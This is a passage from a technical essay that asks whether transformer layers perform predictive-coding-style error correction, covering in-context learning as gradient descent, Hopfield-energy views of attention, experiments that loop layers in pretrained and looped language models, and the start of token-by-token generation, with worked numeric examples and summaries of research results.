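Each example contributes its error multiplied by its input, much as in the weight changes of predictive coding. Applying the change to the query x(q) shifts its prediction by:

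ΔW x(q) = (η/N) Σ (y(i) − W x(i)) (x(i) · x(q))

Attention without the softmax is a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query:

Σ v(i) (k(i) · q)

The two sums are identical if each key is an example's input, each value is that example's error, and the layer multiplies the result by η/N. To arrange this, von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its target into a single token. Their key and query matrices copy only the input, and their value matrix combines the input and target into an error. They left the query token out of the keys and values so only the examples affect the update.

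Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The hidden rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. W is then a single number w. Let it start at 0, and let η/N be 0.1. The errors are 2 and 4, so one gradient step raises w by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, and the prediction becomes 3. The attention layer gets the same result without computing w:

0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3

### An explicit error in the residual stream

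The next step requires the errors under the new weight, but the layer hasn't stored that weight anywhere. The construction solves this by changing the data instead. After the step, the error on an example is:

y(i) − (W + ΔW) x(i) = (y(i) − ΔW x(i)) − W x(i)

Subtracting ΔW x(i) from the target therefore has the same effect on the error as adding ΔW to the weights. The attention layer can compute ΔW x(i) for every example in the same way as for the query. If the weights start at zero, the part of each token that held the target then holds the difference between the original target and the current prediction.

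| Layers applied | Implied w | Left of target 2 | Left of target 4 | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The layers also subtract from the query's entry. This entry starts at 0 because the query's target is missing, so it ends up holding the negative of the prediction, and the output matrix reverses the sign.

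This resembles predictive coding more closely than copy suppression or the opposition between neighbouring layers does, because the residual stream contains an explicit prediction error. If (2, 4) were the only pair, each layer would change w by 0.1 × 2 × (4 − 2w), the same rule that updated the estimate s in the predictive coding example.

| Test | Result for the construction |
|---|---|
| Later computation uses a running prediction | Passes, for the examples |
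| A signal represents the prediction's error | Passes |
| Updates depend on the error and reduce it | Passes, if the step is small enough |
| The same operation repeats and settles | Passes only if the layers share weights |
| Higher levels send predictions down | Fails |

The errors are measured only on the examples. Raising the running prediction for the query by 1 after the first layer would raise the final answer by 1, because no later layer reads that entry. Changing an example's remaining error, however, changes the next update. Raising the second error from 2 to 3 would make the second layer add 2.1 to the prediction instead of 1.5. So the network improves its answer to the query indirectly, by correcting an implied rule against the examples' known answers.

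### What small models learn

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. On 10,000 test problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, its matrices were the same as those in the construction. They then applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, reducing each update by a quarter. The loss kept falling just as it did under gradient descent, although training had applied the layer only once per problem.

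*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this convergence. It proves that, for one linear attention layer trained on standard regression data, weights that carry out one step of gradient descent achieve the lowest possible training loss.

Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. When inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needs a step small enough for the directions with the most variation, so it progresses slowly in the others. Trained models with two or five layers also evened out this variation by transforming the inputs at each layer. When von Oswald and colleagues added such a transformation to gradient descent, it matched the models closely. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies a related method mathematically. According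 to *Context Collapse* (2026), that study shows that the best single layer takes a preconditioned step, which is rescaled differently in different directions.

Restoring the parts of an ordinary transformer weakened the match with gradient descent but didn't eliminate it. With softmax, a head can only average its values, so it can't produce 6 from the targets 2 and 4 unless another matrix scales up the result. In the experiments, one softmax head couldn't match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because one could subtract the unwanted constant that softmax adds to the other. The rescaling step before attention also reduced performance.

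An MLP placed before attention can transform the inputs so that a linear rule fits them. A trained model with this design learned sine waves from ten points about as well as an MLP whose output layer took one gradient step.

Ordinary text also doesn't put an input and its target into one token. A two-layer model given inputs and targets as separate tokens matched the performance of one gradient step, not two. The first layer had apparently learned to copy each target into the token before it, which left only the second layer to perform a gradient step. The copying layer needed softmax to train successfully.

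### Faster than gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues used a more realistic network, a 12-layer model with GPT-2's architecture, including softmax, MLPs, a causal mask and separate weights in every layer. They trained it on problems with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples, then froze it and trained a new linear readout for each layer.

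The predictions improved from layer to layer, but too fast for gradient descent. A single layer sometimes made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The middle layers matched a method called Iterative Newton, with each layer corresponding to about three iterations.

The number example shows the difference in speed. The exact solution is w = 10/5, where 10 is the sum of inputs times targets (1×2 + 2×4) and 5 is the sum of squared inputs (1² + 2²). Iterative Newton improves an estimate M of 1/5 by the rule:

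M ← M + M (1 − 5M)

Starting from M = 0.1, it gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying by 10 gives w, and by 3 the prediction.

| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error at each step, while Newton's method squares it. Fu and colleagues call the convergence of Newton's method second-order, because such methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

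Fu and colleagues also used inputs with 100 times as much variance in half the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to match the transformer, while 21 Newton iterations were still enough. Another method that uses curvature also matched the transformer well, so they claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches similar speeds, so the speed alone doesn't identify the algorithm.

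This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer architecture can learn to refine an answer over its layers, but weaker evidence for a prediction error in the stream. The error that Iterative Newton corrects, 1 − 5M, measures how far M is from the right reciprocal, not how far a prediction is from its target. In the version that Fu and colleagues prove a transformer can run, the targets are not used until the iterations end, and only the last five layers turn the result into a prediction.

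The trained model evidently did something different from the gradient descent construction. A linear readout could recover predictions from its middle layers, but each layer needed its own readout. In the construction, one readout works at every layer because the prediction is always stored in the same place.

### Attention as memory retrieval

Another mathematical parallel treats attention as the retrieval of a memory. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns. Given a damaged or incomplete pattern, it adjusts it towards the stored pattern that it most resembles, and every adjustment lowers a quantity called the energy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, defined such a network for continuous vectors. If the columns of X are the stored patterns x(i), and ξ is the current state, the energy is:

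E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β x(i) · ξ) + ½ |ξ|² + constant

The first term is low when the state matches at least one pattern well, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The update is:

ξ ← X softmax( β Xᵀ ξ )

When β = 1/√d, this update is the attention formula, with the state ξ as the query and the stored patterns X as both keys and values. It is also a gradient descent step on the energy, whose gradient is ξ − X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ). Subtracting this gradient from ξ leaves X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ), which is the updated state.

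Suppose the patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, β is 2, and the state is 0.5. The softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new state is 0.76. The next update moves it to 0.91. Over these two updates, the energy falls from 0.41 to 0.35 and then 0.34. The state settles near 0.96 instead of 1 because the pattern −1 still has a little weight.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates always bring the energy to a stable value. They also proved that one update usually suffices when the patterns are well separated, which matters because a transformer applies each layer only once. When patterns are similar, the network settles on an average of several of them. They report that heads in early transformer layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers mostly average over smaller groups.

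Predictive coding also lowers an energy, but that energy is built from explicit prediction errors. In a Hopfield update, the difference between the state and the retrieved average resembles a prediction error. Attention computes only the average, not this difference, so the parallel provides no error signal of the kind that predictive coding uses.

Ordinary trained attention also doesn't meet the conditions for the parallel. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states that the Hopfield update gives single-head attention when every projection matrix is the identity, but a trained head has separate matrices for queries, keys, values and output. The values it retrieves may not resemble the keys it matched, and adding its output to the residual stream may not lower any simple energy function.

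Several architectures are designed so that each update follows the gradient of an energy. *Energy Transformer* (2023) does this without a separate value matrix, and *NRGPT* (2025), a variant of GPT, does it by building the value and output step from the query and key matrices. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes one NRGPT iteration as very close to one transformer layer with the same weights at every iteration. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026), adding the output of attention to the residual stream is exactly one gradient step on a similar energy if keys and values share one matrix and queries and the output share another.

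These conditions arise because, when an update follows the slope of one smooth energy, changing the first coordinate must affect the update to the second exactly as changing the second affects the update to the first. A rotation breaks this symmetry, and a state that keeps returning to the same point can't always be moving downhill. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022) discusses ways to handle asymmetric weights.

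*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) extends the energy interpretation to several heads and some asymmetric query-key weights, but still requires symmetric value matrices. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) includes a simplified MLP in its energy. Its analysis requires symmetric weights shared across layers and a single matrix for queries, keys and values, and even then a layer follows the gradient only approximately.

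Training can produce the required weights when the task needs them. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) trained one-layer models to clean up a noisy vector, using other vectors from the same source as context. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and the attention step matched one gradient step on a Hopfield-type energy. Hopfield networks are designed for nearly the same task, so this result doesn't show that language models learn similar weights.

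### Do pretrained language models do this?

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, criticizes the abstract by von Oswald and colleagues because it seems to describe models like GPT, while the experiments use small models trained on toy problems. In a comment on another post, *Paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited the claim to the simple problems in the study and mentioned looking for ways to test it in pretrained models.

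*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights carry out gradient descent, and the second is that models trained on ordinary text use it whenever they learn from examples. Constructed weights and models trained on regression support the first claim, but they show little about pretrained models, because regression training directly rewards learning from a list of input-target pairs.

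Shen and colleagues also compared the construction with the weights of LLaMA 7B, an openly available language model from Meta. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match. Applying the same rotation to all keys and queries would fill both matrices with non-zero numbers but leave every dot product between a key and a query unchanged.

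Another objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which can change from prompt to prompt, while the weight matrix is fixed. Softmax might supply roughly the right division, since its weights always sum to one.

A better test is whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order can't affect the result, but it does affect LLaMA's output. However, a language model's mask prevents earlier examples from attending to later ones, while the construction assumes that all examples can attend to one another. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that with a mask, the construction becomes online gradient descent, which processes examples in sequence and isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution.

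In the number example, the mask would change the predictions from 3, 4.5 and 5.25 to 3, 4.74 and 5.73, and the fourth prediction would overshoot to 6.28. The order of the pairs makes no difference there because both fit the rule perfectly. If the second pair were (2, 5), the prediction after two layers would be 5.70 in one order and 5.64 in the other. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out the batch version of gradient descent, but not every version. Shen and colleagues tried two common training algorithms whose results can depend on order, but LLaMA's in-context learning was more sensitive to order than either.

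Their main experiment gave LLaMA up to eight examples in a prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples, changing either all its weights or one layer's value matrix, and then tested it without the examples in the prompt. In-context learning was usually more accurate. The two methods also favoured different tokens, with their ten most probable tokens overlapping less than those from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders.

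This is strong evidence that examples in a prompt don't have the same effect as fine-tuning on them. It is weaker evidence against a small regression hidden in the activations. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over a few examples, which can cause overfitting. Accuracy on a news classification task was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. Most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings also had little overlap with each other, so low overlap with in-context learning isn't very informative. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of weights for a hidden learner, and that the universal claim they tested may be too strong.

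### Equivalences that hold for any weights

A more recent argument does apply to transformers with arbitrary weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt's context on one transformer block is the same as a small change to its MLP's weights. If A(x) is the attention output for the query alone, and δ is what the context adds to it, the change is:

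ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

This version ignores the residual connection, which the full theorem includes. Suppose the attention output is 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the MLP's first weight is 4. The context raises the MLP's first result from 8 to 12. Increasing the weight from 4 to 6 would give the same result without the context, and the formula gives this change of 2.

Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of such weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. But they point out that any sequence of changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss at each step. The result also holds for an untrained network, which hasn't learned to correct anything. They say that the weight change never happens in the hardware, and that the network doesn't compute δ in a single pass. This kind of equivalence therefore isn't evidence for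 an error signal.

The loss is meaningful only under extra assumptions. With linear attention and suitable weights, Dherin and colleagues recover the regression step of von Oswald and colleagues. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem but leaves models trained on language to future work. Kaneko and Baldwin's *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a similar construction for prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. Attention then weights the answers by their scores as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

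### Adding real gradient steps

If attention already learned from the text as gradient descent would, a real gradient step on the same text should add little. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested this on pretrained models. As a model processed a book, Saka computed the loss on its predictions for each block of 128 tokens, then took one gradient step on that loss, changing only some MLP weights in the last quarter of the layers. The model predicted each token before the step that used its error, so no prediction could benefit from an update on its own token.

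Gradient steps reduced the loss by 5–8% in models with ordinary softmax attention. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books. On a subset of 20 books, its loss without gradient steps was 3.093 with 2,000 tokens of earlier text and 3.091 with 32,000, so the longer context barely helped. Gradient steps with the shorter context lowered the loss to 2.922, so they evidently made an adjustment that attention had not.

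The experiment doesn't rule out every form of gradient descent in the activations. The extra steps mainly adapted the models to a document's style and vocabulary and didn't help them answer questions about passages outside the window. A model might still use something like regression to learn a task from a few examples.

The gain was below 1% in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, hybrid models in which three out of four blocks replace softmax attention with a design called Gated DeltaNet. Each of these blocks keeps a matrix S as a memory and updates it at every token. Leaving out the gates that control forgetting, the rule is:

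S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here S k is what the memory currently returns for the key k, and v is the value it should return. The block computes the difference and uses it to correct the memory, so each token triggers one step of gradient descent on a squared error. Saka concludes that these blocks already do what the added gradient steps do. That is plausible, although the hybrid models come from later releases than the Qwen3 models and may differ in other ways.

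Hybrid models therefore compute a prediction error during the forward pass by design. This error is measured against the target v, a vector that the block computes from the current token, and not against the next token. Models that use only softmax attention would have to learn to compute such an error during training, and so far researchers have shown this only in small models trained on tasks such as regression.

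## Running the same layers more than once

In regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues applied a trained attention layer 50 times in a row, with its updates scaled down slightly, and the loss kept falling. A layer that corrects errors should behave like this, because each pass leaves a smaller error for the next. Researchers can run the same check on a language model by sending its vectors through some of the layers again. If those layers refine an answer, the prediction should improve or hold steady.

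In the number example, the estimate starts at 1 and the right value is 2. Repetition can reveal the difference between a block of layers that applies the predictive coding update and one that always adds 0.4.

| Passes | Corrects towards 2 | Always adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.784 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.953 | 3.4 |

After one pass the two blocks look the same. Further passes bring the first block's output closer to 2 and push the second's past it. A block that looks up facts could fail differently. If it turns a state into its capital, its input on the second pass is a city, so it has nothing useful to look up.

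Success on this check is more informative than failure, because the layers above the block have only received vectors that went through it once. They may mishandle a vector that went through it repeatedly, even if that vector contains a better estimate.

### Looping ordinary models

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, looped layers in Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 without changing the weights. They first ran Gemma 2 2B on WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, with three passes through a block of layers and no other change. They tried every possible block. Every version did worse than the normal model, and some fell almost to chance.

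They then used averaging to keep the state near its usual values. If h(0) is the state at the loop boundary in an ordinary forward pass, and h(1), h(2) and so on are the outputs of successive loops, the state after loop t becomes:

ĥ(t) = ( h(0) + h(1) + … + h(t) ) / (t + 1)

They also tried mixing only the latest output with h(0), and giving more weight to outputs that better match h(0). To choose which layers to repeat, they tested every block on WinoGrande again, this time with averaging. The best blocks were roughly 40–60% of the way through each model (layers 10 to 13 in Gemma 2 2B), where Lad and colleagues had found that deleting or swapping layers did the least harm.

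The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the plain average.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | – |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

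Lys and colleagues call the gains "modest but consistent". That description fits Gemma, which improved in ten of twelve cases, but not Llama. They suggest that Gemma tolerates looping better because it rescales vectors both before and after each component, while Llama does so only before. Every gain in the table is smaller than the scores' margin of error, and the WinoGrande gains are on the benchmark they used to choose the layers. As a control, they replaced the loop's effect with random noise of the same size. In the Gemma models, noise never did better than looping, so the direction of the change probably matters. In Llama, noise did slightly better than looping on ARC Easy.

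Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found larger gains with another way of restraining the loop. If g(x) is the output of the block, an ordinary pass moves the state by g(x) − x. Repeating the block K times makes K moves of full size, which takes the state well beyond where the later layers normally receive it. They divided each move by K:

x ← x + (1/K) ( g(x) − x )

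They then mixed the result with the block's ordinary output. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, and changed by no more than 0.3 points in another 12. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For a cleaner test, they fixed the settings in advance and applied them to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which improved on all eight accuracy benchmarks by 0.19 to 1.14 points.

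Six passes without restraint cut average accuracy on 16 tasks by 17.71 points. Plain averaging, using Lys and colleagues' formula, also broke down from about six passes, while the divided steps stayed stable up to 24. The number of looped layers also mattered. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model, looping four middle layers gained 0.55 points, looping six lost 0.82, and looping all 28 lost 27.73.

Stability over 24 passes is weak evidence of convergence because the method almost guarantees it. In the number example, two half-steps of the block that always adds 0.4 take the estimate from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.4, the same result as one ordinary pass. Two half-steps of the correcting block reach 1.36, slightly short of the ordinary 1.4. Dividing the steps therefore tests whether it helps to reach roughly the same result more gradually, without giving the model any more correction. Full-sized repeats test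 whether more correction helps, and ordinary models fail that test. Chen and colleagues also tried several methods designed to speed up convergence to a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. None was reliably better, and they conclude that the middle layers are "not contractive in any useful sense", meaning that repeated passes don't draw different states together.

In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) looped nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B without training, which increased the compute per token by about 25%. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a set of harder maths problems. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is a reason for caution about the gains from looping.

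### A model trained to loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model to loop from the start. The model, called Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two of them, the prelude P, turn the text x into vectors e. Four more form a core R that runs r times, and the last two, the coda C, produce the probabilities p:

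e = P(x)

s(0) = random noise

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core receives e on every loop, much as a predictive coding network keeps its input fixed while its estimate changes. But here a learned matrix combines e with the current state, and no unit is designed to subtract a prediction from e.

Geiping and colleagues trained their model with a random number of loops for each batch of text, averaging about 32 but occasionally much higher. The loss depended only on the output after the last loop, so the earlier loops had no targets of their own. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

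More loops made the trained model much more accurate, and most of the gain came in the first 16. Random guessing would score 25% on each of these benchmarks.

| Loops | ARC Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 43.5% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 69.5% | 64.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

The model solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 35–42% of them with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answers. After 180 billion tokens of training, it was already about five times as accurate on GSM8K as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. But the ordinary model used far less computation per token, and Geiping and colleagues leave a comparison at equal computation to later work.

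As training continued from 180 billion to 800 billion tokens, accuracy on hard tasks barely changed with a single loop, while GSM8K accuracy with 32 loops rose from about 10% to the figures above. The model had learned to rely on repeated loops. This doesn't show that the first loop produces a rough answer, because the model was seldom trained to answer after so few loops.

To study convergence, Geiping and colleagues treated the state after 128 loops as the end point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. Some tokens settled quickly, but the words "really wrong" in a question the model refused to answer took especially long. The distance didn't always shrink from one loop to the next.

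When they plotted the states along their main directions of variation, the states for many tokens moved to a fixed point. Others circled, including the state for the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. The state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider. They suggest that circular paths might help with arithmetic, as angles do in small networks that learn to add, and that the model might use sliders to count how many times the layers have run. They based these interpretations on a few plots and didn't test them by changing the paths.

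The model can also stop early, using a simple rule that ends the looping once the KL divergence between two successive predictions falls below 0.0005. With this rule, questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school maths, and the score on a conversation benchmark barely changed (5.56 instead of 5.63). The rule measures how much the prediction is still changing, not how much error remains, so a confident mistake would also end the looping. The program that runs the model computes the divergence, and the core never receives it.

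### Other looped models

A model can benefit from extra loops even if it wasn't trained with varied loop counts. Aleksandrov, Kurmanji and colleagues (2025), in *Abbie*, trained models of up to 350 million parameters with exactly two loops. Their larger model scored 33.6% on HellaSwag with two loops and 34.8% with eight, compared with 32.5% for an ordinary model. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, its score rose from 21.0% to 27.6%. But its perplexity on ordinary text was lowest at four loops and higher at eight, so a better benchmark score didn't always mean better next-token prediction. The results for this size come from a single training run.

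The AbbIE paper compares two ways of connecting the loops. In AbbIE-C, each loop's output becomes the next loop's input, and the states were still moving apart after 32 loops. AbbIE-D also adds each loop's input to its output, and its states settled. In the same paper, a small version of Geiping and colleagues' design, trained with only two loops, collapsed at every other loop count. So Huginn's tolerance of different loop counts evidently came from its training as well as its architecture.

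According to Sukthanker and Cameron, the looped Ouro models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion training tokens, match ordinary models several times their size. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) applies looping to a foundation model in which small groups of layers repeatedly retrieve from a shared memory and update a hidden state, then produce several tokens at once.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues' *UpLoop* (2026) has the best controlled result of that year. They began training with a shallow model, deepened it by copying layers, and used the computation this saved to loop a middle block. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model averaged 27.52 on 22 tasks, compared with 22.99 for an ordinary model with the same size, data and training computation.

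Looped models don't always do better in such comparisons. Sukthanker and Cameron trained models with 113 million parameters from scratch. The looped one reached a loss of 3.289, while an ordinary model with the same training computation reached a lower loss of 3.250. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) also found that shared layers do worse than independent ones in ordinary language pretraining, although they do better in vision. Repetition saves parameters, but it isn't clearly the best use of computation for predicting text.

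### Do the states settle?

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting.

Supplying the text again on every loop seems to be important for this. In untrained networks, it made most designs stable, and every design without it was unstable. Leaving out the nonlinear part, Blayney and colleagues write one loop as:

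s ← A s + B e

The predictive coding update has the same form, since s + 0.2 × (4 − 2s) equals 0.6s + 0.8. It converges because 0.6 is less than 1, so each loop shrinks what remains of the starting value, while the 0.8 adds the observation's contribution again. For a matrix A, the corresponding number is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which was 0.48 in the converted Llama. As with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted, the shared form alone can't show that a model computes an error.

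Layers can keep changing the vector even after a loop has settled. Blayney and colleagues prove that once the whole block returns its input unchanged, each layer inside it has its own fixed point. If these points differ, the vector keeps moving through the same cycle, and the layers' contributions cancel out over each loop.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) tested the stability of eight models by adding noise. Models that received the text on every loop were largely unaffected even when the noise was fifty times as large as the starting state. The others, which received the text only once, produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large. A predictive coding network would also recover, because the observation stays available. In the number example, an estimate that started at 50 would still end near 2. However,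 training had started the robust models from random states, so it had directly rewarded them for discarding information about their starting state.

### Reading the middle loops

Intermediate predictions are easier to read from looped models than from ordinary ones. Every loop ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction, without a separate lens for each depth.

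Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of the eight models, the top prediction for 76–89% of answer tokens was already final after the first loop. Most of the later change in the probabilities came after the top prediction was final. Huginn was the exception. Only 33% of its tokens were final after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

Extra loops sometimes made predictions worse. The smaller Ouro model, trained with four loops, predicted the next token of its prompts correctly 60.5% of the time at its best and 58.0% after six loops. In the versions of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning, the loss was higher after the last loop than after the first. Predictions shouldn't get worse if each loop corrects the remaining error.

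Harder maths problems didn't make the top prediction change more often either, except in Huginn, where it changed 1.3 times per token for one-digit arithmetic and 1.7 times for three-digit arithmetic. As in the studies of effective depth, averaging over all tokens could hide a few tokens where extra loops matter a lot.

None of this shows that the loops are successive steps of reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn and found no clear chain of thought, only readings that oscillated and depended on which layer of the core they decoded. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model, from mixing information between tokens to adjusting the output. A loop may therefore be more like rerunning a small model from a better starting point than taking the next step in an argument.

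These negative results have limits. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that once a state has converged, skipping later loops or examining their features reveals nothing about how it converged. Its 64 small looped models all solved their training tasks perfectly but ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer problems, and measurements on the late loops couldn't distinguish them. The readings also show only what the output layers can decode, and a model could store an intermediate result in a form those layers can't decode.

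Small models trained on puzzles do produce clear successive drafts. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, describe a 27-million-parameter model that learned Sudoku from about 1,000 examples. It produced a full grid on each cycle, and rule violations gradually disappeared. Training scored every intermediate answer against the solution, which probably explains why the drafts are readable. A simpler model of this kind did much worse when its designers removed the connection that fed its starting state into every step. Sudoku also has a single correct grid to converge on, unlike most text.

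### Adding refinement to an existing model

Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, added a trained refinement module to small language models. Before the model produces an answer, one controller chooses how many refinement steps to take, up to three, and another chooses a direction v and a step size α for each:

h ← h + αv

During training, the training program uses the correct answer to compute a reward for each step, equal to the increase in that answer's log-probability minus a small penalty. The trained module has no access to the answer or the reward, so it must select its steps from the hidden state alone.

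The module raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, from 58.1% with fine-tuning alone to 77.7%. A prompt with five examples reached 73.5%, so simpler methods could achieve much of this gain. But the correct answer's average log-probability rose with each step, so the module seems to have learned to improve its predictions gradually.

Adding loops to larger models has been less successful. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on the same data with and without a loop. The loop raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 48.3%, partly because the looped model finished more answers within the length limit. The loop made no significant difference to the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models.

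*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) reports a larger gain at 27 billion parameters. Each layer receives a small share of its own earlier output, and the model can make up to four passes per token. The model scored 61.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions, 15 points above a model with matched fine-tuning. This score is an upper limit because it assumes an oracle picks the best number of passes for each question. For comparison, four independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 68% of the time.

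### What looping implies for ordinary transformers

Trained looped models pass the repetition part of the fourth test by design, and many also approach a stable result. They partly pass the first test, because each loop works on the state left by the previous one, and in Huginn the predictions from that state improve with more loops. It is still unclear whether they pass the second and third tests. These architectures have no unit designed to compute an error, and none of these studies found a learned signal that measures an error and controls the next update.

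Looping does create a path from higher layers to lower ones, since the top of the block feeds the bottom on the next pass. But the fifth test requires the lower layers to treat what they receive as a prediction of their own activity and subtract it. In a looped model, they receive the whole state and don't use it this way.

Ordinary transformers do much worse when their layers are repeated. Full-sized repeats damage them, and restrained repeats of a few middle layers usually add about a point at best. Those layers are therefore partly compatible with refinement, but the results don't suggest that they normally work by refinement. Huginn improved over 16 loops because its training, unlike ordinary training, included repeated passes and supplied the text on each one.

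Even the small gains could occur without error correction. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues argued that many layers act like separate estimates whose errors partly cancel. Lys and colleagues' most reliable method averages the outputs of several passes, which could make it slightly more accurate than a single pass even if no layer detected the previous pass's errors.

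## Generating text one token at a time

An ordinary transformer runs through its layers only once per token, but it generates text in a loop, with each new token added to the input for the next forward pass. The result of one pass can therefore affect the next, and in principle evidence that an earlier prediction was wrong can too.

### The generation loop

In the earlier three-token example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To generate text, a sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It often first divides the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.87, and at a temperature of zero the program always takes the top token. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. This continues until the chosen token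 is one that marks the end of the text.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, express the effect of the attention mask as a formula. If h(l, i) is the vector at position i after layer l, and B is everything the next layer does, then:

h(l+1, i) = B( h(l, 1), h(l, 2), …, h(l, i) )

No position after i appears on the right, so a new token can't change any earlier vector. Programs that run language models therefore store the keys and values from earlier positions and compute only the new position at each step.

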